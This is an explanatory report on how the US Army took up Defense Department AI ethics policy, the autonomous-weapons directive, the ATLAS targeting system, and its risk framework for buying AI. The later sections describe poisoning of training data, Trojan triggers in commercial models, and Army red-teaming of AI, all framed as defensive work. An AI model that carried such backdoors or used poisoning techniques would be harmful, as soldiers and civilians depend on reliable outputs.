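# How the US Army applied the Defense Department's AI ethical principles and responsible AI policy

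## What the Defense Department required and which Army offices took it up

On April 10, 2020, the US Army published a short statement promising to abide by the five ethical principles for AI that the Defense Department had announced about six weeks earlier. The U.S. Army (2020) added that commanders would keep full responsibility for the weapons they employ, including those that use AI, and that the purpose of AI was to "enhance, not replace human judgment".

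The Defense Department wrote the principles and makes AI policy for all the armed services. Each service then has to turn that policy into instructions for the people who design, buy, test and use its systems. Three more department documents followed the principles: a memorandum on "Responsible AI" in 2021, a plan for carrying it out in 2022, and a January 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomy in weapons. Breaking Defense reported that officials added ethical principles to the directive that new weapons programs must follow. Army Futures Command, the headquarters for modernization, and its AI office in Pittsburgh were the first in the Army to take up the work.

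### The five principles

The principles began as recommendations from the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers then chaired by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google. When the Department of Defense announced the principles in February 2020, it made its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) the focal point for putting them into practice. No other military had adopted such principles, according to the department's *Memo Outlines DOD Plans for Responsible Artificial Intelligence*.

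The principles cover AI of any scale, in combat and in office work, so they apply to an Army payroll tool as well as an armed robot. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defense, restated them in the Department of Defense (2021) memorandum. Each principle is one sentence long there, so the manager of an Army program, such as one building software that picks out vehicles in drone video for an intelligence analyst, has to work out what would satisfy it.

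The first principle, *responsible*, requires department personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and to remain responsible for how they develop, deploy and use AI. The vehicle-spotting program would need named people who answer for the software at each stage. It would also have to give the analyst enough time and information to exercise judgment and reject a wrong label.

*Equitable* means that the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias. In this case, the bias may come from gaps in the training data that have nothing to do with race or sex. A model trained on desert footage may miss vehicles in snow, or mistake a truck that farmers drive in one country for a military one. The program would have to look for such gaps and test for them.

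To be *traceable*, a system must have methods, data sources and design documents that others can audit, and the relevant personnel must have an "appropriate understanding" of how it works. Here that means keeping records of where the footage came from, who labeled it and which software version is in the field, and training the analyst. The requirement is hard to meet with a commercial model whose maker keeps its training data secret.

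A *reliable* system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service. For example, the Army might define a program's use as analyzing daytime video from one type of drone. It would then have to test the program again after each software update, and analyzing night footage would be a new use with its own tests.

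Under the *governable* principle, designers must build in the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. For the vehicle spotter, that could mean an alarm when the error rate rises and an off switch that someone on duty has the authority to use.

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in warfare, worried that the principles were "a bit of an ethics-washing project" and said the word "appropriate" was open to many interpretations (The Washington Times, 2020). The word appears in the definitions of two of the five principles, responsible and traceable, and neither definition sets a standard for it. Two Army programs could therefore do very different amounts of work and both report that they had complied. It is easier to check whether a deployed system has an off switch.

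### The 2021 memorandum and the Pathway

Hicks signed her memorandum on May 26, 2021. Besides reaffirming the principles, she set out the department's approach to applying them, which it calls Responsible AI, under six "foundational tenets":

1. Governance: structures for oversight and accountability, both department-wide and in each component (the department's word for its parts, such as the military services and the defense agencies).
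2. Warfighter trust: education and training, and a testing framework that includes real-time monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence and feedback from users.
3. AI product and acquisition lifecycle: tools, policies and guidance for managing risk from development through purchase and use.
4. Requirements validation: writing Responsible AI into the formal requirements that an AI system has to meet.
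5. Responsible AI ecosystem: cooperation with other agencies, universities, companies and allies.
6. AI workforce: recruiting, training and keeping people who understand Responsible AI.

The tenets are areas of work. They set out what the department's offices had to build so that programs could follow the principles. Someone inspecting a single Army system could judge whether it was traceable, but not whether it met the tenet on workforce.

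Hicks asked little of the Army at first. Each military department had 14 days to name a colonel or civilian equivalent to represent it on a Responsible AI Working Council under the JAIC. The JAIC would train the representatives, and the council would then write the detailed plan, with the final version due within 150 days, by late October 2021. Hicks also wanted a framework for finding and developing staff with the right skills, and recommendations for incorporating Responsible AI into AI purchases.

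The Defense Department's plan is the 2022 Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, the Pathway has 64 "lines of effort", grouped by tenet and assigned to particular organizations. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which succeeded the JAIC in 2022, is responsible for central guidance and policy, and the components, including the Army, carry out the work. CDAO officials told GAO that one of the first tasks completed was for components to designate or hire a Responsible AI lead to support the rest of the work from within.

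This arrangement makes sense in a department whose parts buy everything from payroll software to missiles, but it left each component to identify its own money, people and expertise for the lines of effort it received. A service that was short of any of these could fall behind without breaking a rule. Progress has been slow across the department, and 29 of the 64 lines of effort remained incomplete as of April 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.

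### Futures Command, the AI Task Force and AI2C

The Army began organizing for AI before the Defense Department adopted its AI ethical principles. In 2018 it created Futures Command, based in Austin, Texas, to lead modernization. In February 2019 the command activated an AI Task Force to lead the Army's AI efforts and coordinate them with the department's. The Army's April 2020 statement listed eleven fields the task force was working in, including autonomous ground and air vehicles, sensing, navigation and the protection of soldiers. The list did not include ethics, but the Army treated the principles as a condition on all of this work.

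The task force's chief AI ethics officer was Colonel David Barnes, a professor and deputy head of the Department of English and Philosophy at the US Military Academy at West Point. He had also served for more than 30 years as an armor officer, including in Iraq and Afghanistan. He researched the ethics of war and of new technology, and he advised the Army on how to bring ethics, law and policy into the design, development, testing and field use of AI. The post was advisory, so its effect depended on whether program managers asked for his advice and took it.

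Barnes, an Army ethicist, also assisted the Defense Innovation Board and the JAIC, the department's central AI office. He was a senior adviser to the JAIC's subcommittee on Responsible AI while the department was still working out what Responsible AI would involve. The JAIC ran a pilot course for "Responsible AI Champions", and in 2021 Hicks told it to base the Working Council's training on that pilot.

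By October 2021 the task force had become the Artificial Intelligence Integration Center, or AI2C, at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. In *Army's Pittsburgh-based center accelerates development of AI applications*, Park (2021), an Army captain on the center's staff, wrote that AI2C led the Army's AI strategy, advised the teams responsible for the Army's modernization priorities, and ran training programs with the university. The Army AI Strategy had five lines of effort to modernize the Army by 2035, and the fifth was to ensure that the Army introduced and used AI ethically.

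Most of Park's article, however, is about speed. AI2C's goal was to shorten the time it takes to buy AI and get it to soldiers. His example of success is a system that went from concept to working order in 10 months, in time for an Army experiment in 2020. The same small center was supposed to speed up AI programs and make sure they were ethical. The two aims can be compatible, since soldiers will not use a tool they distrust. But testing and documentation take time, so an office with a deadline has a reason to do less of both.

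In October 2025 the Army merged Futures Command with its training command to form the Transformation and Training Command (Edwards, 2025, *Army Futures Command, TRADOC Merge to Form T2COM*). It activated the new command in Austin on October 2. The Army's account of the ceremony, *Transformation and Training Command activated* (Borgeson, 2025), lists three subordinate commands: Recruiting Command, Combined Arms Command, and Futures and Concepts Command. It does not mention AI2C or the ethics post.

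Futures and Concepts Command seems the most likely place for the old command's AI work. It became active in February 2026 and has more than 25,000 people. According to the U.S. Army, its duties include documenting requirements and running experiments, so its staff would be well placed to write Responsible AI into Army requirements, as the fourth tenet calls for. It is not publicly clear whether AI2C moved there, went elsewhere or closed, or whether anyone now holds the post that Barnes held.

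### The January 2026 strategy

While the Army was reorganizing, the department changed what it meant by Responsible AI. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy under the name Department of War, which the department has also used since September 2025. In the memorandum, he called for an "AI-first" fighting force and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026).

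Hegseth gave Responsible AI one paragraph, under a heading that called for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism". In it, he required the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Usage policies are the conditions AI companies set on what customers may do with their models. He gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also barred models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and told the CDAO to produce benchmarks for model objectivity within 90 days, for use as a primary criterion in buying models.

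Hegseth's two demands concern the products that suppliers sell, while the 2020 principles bind the department itself, covering how carefully its people act, what they test and what records they keep. In theory, an Army program can satisfy both the demands and the principles by buying a model that comes with no restrictions, then testing it, documenting it and adding an off switch.

The principles that the Army's 2020 promise refers to probably remain department policy. Hegseth neither repealed nor reaffirmed them, and Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) called them "conspicuously absent". He ordered the CDAO to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with his memorandum, which could eventually affect the principles. But nine months later, GAO still described Responsible AI as the approach that implements them.

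The principles may now carry less weight. Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the areas where he wanted "blockers" removed, and he set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board with authority to waive any requirement not set by statute. The department adopted the principles by memorandum, so the board could apparently waive a testing or documentation rule that rests on them alone. Each service chief, including the Army's, also had 30 days to name an "AI Integration Lead" to work with the CDAO on bringing AI into how the force fights, but Hegseth did not mention the Responsible AI leads whom the components had already appointed under the Pathway.

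President Trump added further requirements in June 2026 through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). National security agencies must ensure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and commanders are accountable for keeping its use within the Constitution and privacy law. Some of this resembles the 2020 principles. "Controllable", for instance, means that people can monitor and correct a system, which overlaps with much of the 2020 "governable" principle. But the memorandum does not name the principles, and it has no real counterpart to the traceable principle's requirement for auditable methods and data sources. Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and told the department to revise its other AI policies to match once new governance guidance was issued.

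On October 20, 2026, John Tenaglia, the department's head of contracting policy, sent acquisition leaders in the Army and elsewhere templates for buying large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Harper (2026) explains in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that buyers must get enough information from the contractor to judge whether a model is "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Those two requirements come from a 2025 executive order, not from Hegseth's strategy. Compliance is mandatory, but buyers can adjust the templates' wording to the risk of each purchase. The templates also give Army contracting officers language to paste into a solicitation, which the one-sentence principles of 2020 did not do.

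The CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office on November 13, 2026, after Trump told agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence", according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Vincent (2026) points out in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that existing programs continue and that the change of wording does not alter existing AI regulations. The office's redesigned website, which used to list other officials too, now lists only its chief, Cameron Stanley, and his principal deputy, so Army staff and outsiders cannot learn from it who, if anyone, runs the Responsible AI division.

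## The ATLAS targeting system and the rules on autonomous weapons

In early 2019, a year before the Defense Department adopted its AI ethical principles, the Army posted a notice on a federal contracting website seeking technology for the Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System (ATLAS). The Army wanted AI that would let armored vehicles "acquire, identify, and engage targets at least 3X faster" than crews could by hand. The news site Quartz reported the plan under a headline about "AI-Powered Killing Machines", and within days the Army was rewriting the notice, according to Defense One's *US Military Changing ‘Killing Machine’ Robo-tank Program After Controversy*.

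Some of the alarm came from military vocabulary. Breaking Defense's *Fear & Loathing In AI* explained that soldiers use "lethality" for anything that makes a weapon more effective, and that "engage" can mean anything from destroying a target to talking to someone. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, thought the notice came close to the United Nations' definition of lethal autonomy. The Army had apparently not told the JAIC, the department's AI center, about the project. Within hours of the posting, the center's director contacted the Army to head off a "firestorm" of bad press.

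In a paragraph added to the notice, the Army placed the project under Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, and promised to evaluate every use of AI in ATLAS against the department's "legal and ethical standards". Quartz's *When is a killer robot tank not a killer robot tank* reprinted the paragraph. An Army official told Defense One that the Office of the Secretary of Defense had "suggested" the changes to the Army's AI Task Force. The plans for ATLAS stayed the same. The department was still drafting its AI ethical principles, so it is unclear which ethical standards the Army meant.

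### How ATLAS works

ATLAS takes over most of what a gunner does before firing. Its sensors scan for possible targets, and machine-learning software assesses whether each one is hostile and aims a 50mm cannon at it. Breaking Defense reported later in 2019 that the software has no physical connection to the trigger, so only a soldier can fire the cannon.

Bruce Jette, then the Army's head of acquisition, had ordered an experimental turret that would use ATLAS. He told Breaking Defense that engineers would first make the system as fast as possible. They would then debug it and add safety features and human controls before connecting it to a weapon, first without ammunition and then in a live-fire test planned for June 2020. The human operator is usually the slowest part of such a system, so engineers who tune it for speed first may be reluctant to give the operator more time later.

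The Army later changed "Automated" in the name to "Aided". An undated description from DVIDS, the military's media service, credits the system to two Army research centers and still calls it "emerging". The description says a crew using ATLAS can engage three targets in the time it would normally take to engage one, but it includes no test results. It is unclear whether the Army is still developing ATLAS or ever gave it to ordinary units.

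### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive dates from 2012. The Army's added paragraph described it as "updated in 2017", but that update only corrected titles and references, according to the summary of changes in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012). The department first revised the directive substantially in January 2023.

The central rule in the revised text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is that designers must let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The rule applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human input, and it counts as autonomous even if a person can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator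 has selected.

Three top officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon in a senior review before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. Among other things, they check that the weapon will finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended and, if it can't, will stop or request instructions. Before fielding, tests must also show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behavior.

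Four kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review, though not from the rule on human judgment or from ordinary testing and legal review:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode.
2. Autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, under an operator's supervision. They may target equipment but not people.
3. Autonomous weapons that defend deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, under the same conditions of supervision and targeting.
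4. Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as radar jammers.

In cases of "urgent military need", any one of the reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. Under the 2012 version, all three had to agree, according to Breaking Defense. Even with a waiver, a separate rule requires the Army and other services to have lawyers review each weapon. Congress later passed a provision on notification of waivers, which AGORA summarizes in *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

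Senior review may be rare. In 2019 the Pentagon told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed it. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that in January 2023 a department official declined to tell campaigners whether any had gone through it since. Without a published decision, outsiders cannot learn what level of human judgment the reviewers consider "appropriate".

### What changed in 2023

Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who oversaw the revision, called the changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", Breaking Defense reported. He also told reporters that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon or cover science and technology work. An Army laboratory could therefore build an experimental turret that selects its own targets, and would need approval only once the project entered formal development.

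The main change for Responsible AI was that any AI in an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must now be consistent with the AI ethical principles and the Pathway. Officials must verify this in a senior review, but a semi-autonomous weapon such as ATLAS does not go through that review, so the Army largely checks its own work. The revision also required the CDAO and the under secretary for research to turn the principles into "concrete, testable requirements", which would give Army testers a more definite standard than the word "appropriate".

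The 2023 text also has a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review, and it created a working group that the Army can ask for advice. The exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles appears to be new as well, since Breaking Defense listed only the other three exemptions in its account of the 2012 version. If the Army sends armed robots into battle, this exemption could allow them to shoot down incoming missiles with weapons that had not gone through senior review.

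The Department of Defense left much of the practical work to the services. The Army has to test its weapons, monitor them for changes that call for new tests, and certify that operators have learned to exercise appropriate judgment. It also has to submit weapons for senior review when they need it. Public sources do not make clear how the Army decides which weapons need that review, or who in the Army makes the decision.

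### Which versions of ATLAS would need senior review

ATLAS counts as semi-autonomous when a gunner does the firing. The software in such a weapon may find, identify, track and prioritize targets, as long as the operator controls the decision to select each one. A gunner makes that decision by looking at the vehicle ATLAS has found, deciding that it is an enemy tank and firing. The Army could develop and field this version without senior review, but it should document why the weapon is exempt.

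Jette suggested that the Army might go further in the future, with an officer studying images from a drone and clearing a whole platoon of robots to fire. In one example he gave Breaking Defense, the system identifies five targets, a person approves them, and the gun engages only those five. This would need the automated trigger that ATLAS lacks. Under the directive's definitions, the robots would probably be semi-autonomous weapons because the officer has selected the targets, although the outlet thought they would be supervised autonomous weapons. The directive gives "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as an example of a specific target group. The platoon could therefore go into service without senior review, even though no person would fire the shots.

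The answer would be different if the officer cleared the robots to destroy any tank of a certain model in a valley, because the robots would then be choosing which vehicles to attack. A type of tank is not a specific target group, so a weapon designed to work this way would be autonomous and would need senior review.

A turret that searched for tanks and fired on the ones it chose would also need senior review, even if the crew had an override button. The exemption for supervised weapons covers defense, such as the systems the Army has installed on tanks to shoot down incoming rockets, but not hunting enemy vehicles. The Army would need the same review to add an autonomous mode to the ordinary ATLAS later.

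### The argument over human judgment

Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the group that drafted the original directive on autonomous weapons, told Breaking Defense in 2019 that it was "a common misconception" that US policy keeps a "human in the loop". People usually use that phrase to mean that a person approves each attack. Scharre compared senior review to a stop sign, where drivers halt, look around and then go. Scharre (2023) is his commentary on the revised directive.

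The misconception persisted in June 2026, when NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quoted a department official as saying that, under the directive, an operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive's 2023 text does not support this, unless being in the loop means only that someone switched the weapon on. It defines autonomous weapons as ones that need no further human input once activated, and sets out how to get them approved.

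Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI at the University of Sheffield and a spokesperson for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, argued in DSIAC's *U.S. Army Clarifies Rules on Autonomous Armed Robots* (2019) that a person who can only veto the weapon's choice of target lacks "meaningful human control". He wanted people to deliberate on the legitimacy of targets before every attack. ATLAS gives the soldier more than a veto, since the weapon doesn't fire until the soldier fires it. But people tend to trust computer output, a habit known as automation bias, and a gunner in a hurry may approve whatever target the software selects.

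Scharre told Quartz that ATLAS was mainly meant to give gunners more time to respond. A gunner who no longer has to search for targets could take longer to decide whether to shoot. But the Army said the system would allow three engagements in the time of one, which suggests that crews would spend the extra time on more targets.

Jette argued that soldiers under extreme stress "may make more mistakes than robots" that have the right settings. That may be true, but the Army has not published the test results needed to compare their error rates. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, told Breaking Defense that the military should build and test such systems, then use the data to decide what tasks to give them. Russell was more worried about where the work would lead. He said that if an officer clears an attack on a whole group, the algorithm is already making the decisions about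 recognizing targets and firing. He expected fully autonomous tanks to follow soon.

An Army lawyer, DiNapoli (2026), has since called for a stricter standard in *The End of the Loop*. He argues that the department should drop the idea of a human in the loop, because it sets no minimum for what that person must know or do. One of his examples is C-RAM, an Army gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator authorizes it to fire but has very little time to think. DiNapoli would instead require meaningful human control of a system, which generally exists "if a human maintains the ability to understand and shape its outcomes". People could exercise some of that control earlier, while designing and testing the system.

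His standard would also cover more of the Army's software. In 2020 the Army tested a chain of three AI tools. TITAN gathers data from many sources, Prometheus recognizes threats and produces their coordinates, and FIRESTORM matches each target with a weapon. The Army legal adviser Michael Meier pointed out that the directive doesn't apply to these tools because none of them is a weapon system. The department's policy therefore covers a system that aims one tank's gun but not software that proposes targets for many weapons at once.

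This gap is the best argument for DiNapoli's proposal. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also proposes treating the software that selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system. DiNapoli's definition is less convincing as a test. He does not specify how well a person must understand a system, so two programs could interpret "understand" as differently as they now interpret "appropriate". Several other definitions of meaningful human control include the ability to stop an attack, but he leaves it out because he thinks it would conflict with weapons that countries already use. The US government has repeatedly rejected international proposals for meaningful human control.

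### The directive in late 2026

President Trump's June 2026 order required the department to update the directive by early September and to review the policy every year after that. The White House wanted the new version to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command". As of early December, the 2023 text appears to be the latest public version, and it is unclear whether the department has issued a new one. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned the department against using the rewrite to shorten testing or weaken human judgment, according to his office.

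Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) had already claimed that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January AI strategy "apparently removed" the human judgment requirement. This seems to be wrong, because the requirement is in the directive, which Trump treated as current policy when he ordered the update five months later. The department official who spoke to NOTUS that month also cited it as current.

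The requirement looks less secure than it used to. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive rules that do not come from a statute, and this one is only department policy. The board could not waive it if Congress made it law, and in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved language to do that in its draft of the defense bill for fiscal year 2027. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) explains that the draft would write both the human judgment rule and senior review into law. Operators would need a way to supervise weapons and stop them. The military would have to keep records of how a system selected its targets and log failures and near misses in a central repository.

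The House committee's version is less specific and leaves most details to the Pentagon. Liang thought it was uncertain whether the Senate provisions would become law, and it is unclear whether any of them are in a final bill. They would also depend on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that the weapons work in realistic conditions, and the department had asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

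The department is preparing for wider use of autonomous weapons. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in early October 2026, and an internal memo has since set deadlines for settling the details of the plan, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

Army Cyber Command is deciding for itself how closely people should oversee its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. The directive exempts autonomous "cyberspace capabilities", so its rules on human judgment and senior review do not apply to the command's software. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said in October 2026 that all of its work was "human-in-the-loop" for now, but that his staff watch the agents daily and weekly to determine "what we should let them do on their own" (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command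 charts course for human-AI equilibrium*).

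## The Army's responsible AI strategy and its risk framework for buying AI

Directive 3000.09 covers weapons, but much of the AI the Army buys is for other uses. In 2024 two Army offices were working on broader guidance. David Barnes and his team at AI2C, the Army's AI center in Pittsburgh, were writing a responsible AI strategy that focused on ethics. The Army's acquisition office was drafting a framework, mostly about security, to help program managers decide how much protection an AI product needs. The Army has not published either as binding policy.

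### The strategy Barnes described

Barnes, then the Army's chief AI ethics officer, outlined his plan at a defense data symposium in February 2024. According to DefenseScoop's *Army strategizes to promote ‘responsible AI’ adoption*, it had four lines of effort:

1. Workforce: building up experts in responsible AI, and working out what everyone in the Army, "from the youngest private up to the secretary", needs to know about AI.
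2. Collaboration: working more productively with the rest of government, universities and industry.
3. Governance: extending oversight across the whole Army, possibly through a Responsible AI Board.
4. Metrics: using existing federal principles and guidelines to develop measures for judging the Army's uses of AI and their risks.

The metrics could have made the most difference, because the 2020 principles give a program manager no way to measure compliance. A few weeks later, Barnes showed a military health panel what measuring it might involve. The slides, *Some AI Considerations* (Barnes, 2024), set out seven checkpoints in an AI project. The team first estimates the project's risk and chooses its measures, then compares the model against them. A decision on whether the system is ready to field follows, with a legal review, and then a check that users receive a complete product. After that,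 the team collects users' feedback and keeps monitoring the system. The slides give no scores or thresholds for deciding whether a system is good enough.

Barnes was still asking where a board might fit in the Army's leadership structure, which would have largely determined how much power it had. A board that reported to the secretary of the Army might be able to stop a program, while one inside AI2C could probably only advise.

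He told DefenseScoop that the strategy "probably won't ever be published" on its own. He thought the Defense Department took a narrow view of responsible AI, which then became "an afterthought", and he wanted it built into the Army's next AI strategy and other policies. That is sensible, since a busy program office can easily ignore a separate ethics document, but it also means that outsiders cannot check whether the Army followed the plan. The March 2024 slides are the last clear public trace of the plan, and there is no public sign that the Army created the board. Some of Barnes's ideas may have gone into internal guidance.

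### Who would have the expertise

Researchers at the Army War College had already studied what soldiers would need to know. In *Trusting AI*, Pfaff, Lowrance and colleagues (2023) drew on two years of observing exercises in which the XVIII Airborne Corps used commercial AI to help find targets in imagery. The corps's commander had asked, "How do I trust this system?" The researchers answered that trust depends on understanding where the AI is working, what it is supposed to do, and how it takes in data and presents results.

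They concluded that nearly everyone in the military will need some knowledge of AI and data. They argued that an air force can manage with a minority who know how to fly, but the Army cannot leave AI to a few specialists. This is more urgent because, if both sides use AI to find targets, the side that completes the process faster wins, so soldiers will tend to rely on the machine even when that means taking extra risks.

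Pfaff and colleagues also recommended a technology corps and new skill identifiers, the codes that mark special qualifications in a soldier's record. The Army took a step in that direction with the career path announced in *Army establishes new AI, machine learning career path for officers* (U.S. Army, 2025). This should give the Army more specialists, but it does little for the privates and battalion commanders who have to use what those specialists build.

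In *Chaplains as AI Ethicists in the U.S. Army*, published in Army Chemical Review, Army chaplain and ethics instructor Benjamin Reed proposed using chaplains as a cheaper source of ethical expertise. The Chaplain Corps already sends some of its members to graduate school in ethics, and Reed wanted it to train some of them in AI. They could assess a system's ethical effects, work with its designers and teach other soldiers. He suggested posting them to the CDAO, where an Army ethics officer already worked, or to commands supporting Futures Command.

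The plan has the advantage of using people and money that the Army already has. Reed's claim that chaplains are "especially qualified" is harder to accept, because a chaplain with a degree in ethics could ask a contractor good questions about a targeting model but would need a lot of technical training to judge the answers. Reed also gives his ethicists no power to delay a system, so a program manager could overrule them as easily as Barnes.

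### The AI Layered Defense Framework

The acquisition office's main concern was how to buy commercial AI quickly without introducing hidden flaws. Young Bang, the office's principal deputy, expected companies to keep building better algorithms than the Army could. But an enemy might "poison" a commercial model by adding false examples to its training data, or plant a Trojan that makes it malfunction when triggered.

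Bang told reporters in April 2024 that his office's work was in line with the department's policies on responsible AI. But he described the framework itself as a way to look at "cyber risks and vulnerabilities" in other people's algorithms, according to DefenseScoop's *Army rethinks its approach to AI-enabled risks via Project Linchpin* (2024). AFCEA's *Army Officials Plan to Reduce Cyber Risks of Artificial Intelligence* reported that he also promised to find the framework a better name. In May the Army unveiled it as "#DefendAI", a name officials said ChatGPT had suggested.

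According to Breaking Defense's *DefendAI* (2024), that first outline sorted AI by the kind of system it would go into. Weapons and tactical systems were high risk because an error could kill someone, and they needed defenses tailored to each use. Accounting software and public websites were medium risk and could share standard defenses. Systems cut off from wider networks were low risk.

On July 31, 2024, the Army gave industry until the end of August to comment on a fuller version. This version listed about 30 types of risk or attack and about 60 controls to reduce them, Bang said in Federal News Network's *Army wraps up 100-day sprint, plots next steps for AI*. He wanted companies to point out the gaps. The replies would also help the Army write requirements for later competitions and contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Army plans for faster AI adoption, for defense too* (2024).

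Jennifer Swanson, the deputy assistant secretary in charge of the framework, gave the most detailed public account of it that December. Swanson (2024), in *The Calculus of Caution*, described three layers:

1. Layer 1 is for widely useful tools that could do only limited harm if someone compromised them. Her example is using a navigation app to find lunch. Every AI product gets at least this basic protection.
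2. Layer 2 is for software of strategic value to fewer users, with stronger defenses against the main risks.
3. Layer 3 is for AI of high value that "cannot be compromised", and it gets the most advanced defenses available.

Swanson compared the choice to buying locks, saying that a child's piggy bank doesn't need a bank vault's lock. Because every extra defense takes money and time, she wanted program managers to use the fewest that would reduce the risk to a reasonable level.

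Managers would assess their own products, and Swanson does not mention anyone checking their answers. A manager behind schedule would have a reason to choose Layer 1 or 2. The May outline was less open to this problem, because whether a product is a weapon is harder to dispute than how valuable it is.

### The bill of materials

The Army originally wanted much more information from its suppliers. In 2023 Bang called for an AI bill of materials, modeled on the lists of components that some software companies already provide. According to Trail of Bits' *Our response to the US Army’s RFI on developing AIBOM tools* (2024), the Army's proposed version had three parts: a list of the software used to build and test the model; a description of the model's design, training data, settings and intended use; and a record of where the data came from.

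Companies objected because they feared that a customer could use the information to copy an algorithm, or let a competitor do so, as the law firm Wiley explained in *Department of Defense is Tackling AI Challenges, Considering Bills of Materials*. By April 2024 Bang had scaled the plan back to a "summary card", which he compared to a baseball card. It would list a few statistics about the algorithm and its purpose. Breaking Defense reported that he focused instead on building up the Army's own ability to test AI.

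Trail of Bits, a security company, pointed out that attackers can poison a model by controlling the order of its training data, which even a full list of components would not show. It also thought practical tools for tracing data automatically were years away. Still, a buyer who knows what data went into a model has a much better idea of what to test for.

The Army was firmer about ordinary software. Its *Software Bill of Materials Policy*, issued in August 2024, required component lists in nearly all new software purchases by February 2025. An Army buyer can therefore expect to learn which code libraries a product contains, but may not learn which images its AI was trained on.

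### Break AI

The Army added the testing effort, Break AI, in August 2024. Ordinary software gives the same output for the same input, so testers can check it against the right answer. Bang expected AI to become less predictable as it grew more capable. In Breaking Defense's *Break and counter* (2024), he asked how the Army could test something when "we don't know what the outcome or the behaviors are going to be". He wanted companies to help develop the testing tools. Swanson wanted the Army to be "totally confident" that a model would give soldiers the right answer, but it seems that no test of such a system could justify that much confidence.

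The Army had little experience attacking its own AI to find weaknesses. Nathaniel Bastian, a lieutenant colonel at the Army Cyber Institute, was helping to work out how to quantify the security risks. He said in AFCEA's *Army Cyber Researchers Develop AI Red Teaming Capabilities* that the office that normally plays the enemy in Army security tests had never played that role against AI. His institute was developing a platform that simulates attacks on a model and reports what went wrong. But he thought it could take another couple of years to give test engineers the training and tools to do this widely.

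The Army has not published any results from Break AI. In March 2026 its armaments center in New Jersey was still asking for research on detecting poisoned data, certifying training data and explaining a model's output, according to *Army eyes artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning assurance* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026). The center will take proposals until 2031.

### Swanson's jammed drone

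Swanson illustrates the risks with an attack drone whose communications the enemy jams as it nears the front. The drone must continue its mission using only onboard data to navigate, identify targets and decide when to attack. She does not assign the drone to a layer, but it clearly belongs in Layer 3. She calls it semi-autonomous, but it would need senior review as an autonomous weapon unless an operator had selected its targets beforehand.

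The framework would most help the drone meet the *reliable* principle, which includes security. Layer 3 defenses should make it harder for an enemy to corrupt the drone's data. But the drone could also fail with clean data if it flew somewhere unfamiliar. Bharat Patel, who ran Project Linchpin, the Army's pipeline for developing and checking AI, told DefenseScoop that a vision model made for Europe would not work unchanged in the Pacific, partly because the trees are different. The Army would have to test the drone separately for each region, with its radio link cut.

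If the training images included very few ambulances, the drone might mistake one for an army truck. That would be a failure under the *equitable* principle, even though no enemy had tampered with anything. The framework might catch the problem, because Swanson mentions poor-quality data as a danger and planned to include risks from training data. But the two attacks she names, data poisoning and model stealing, are deliberate, and she does not discuss unintended bias.

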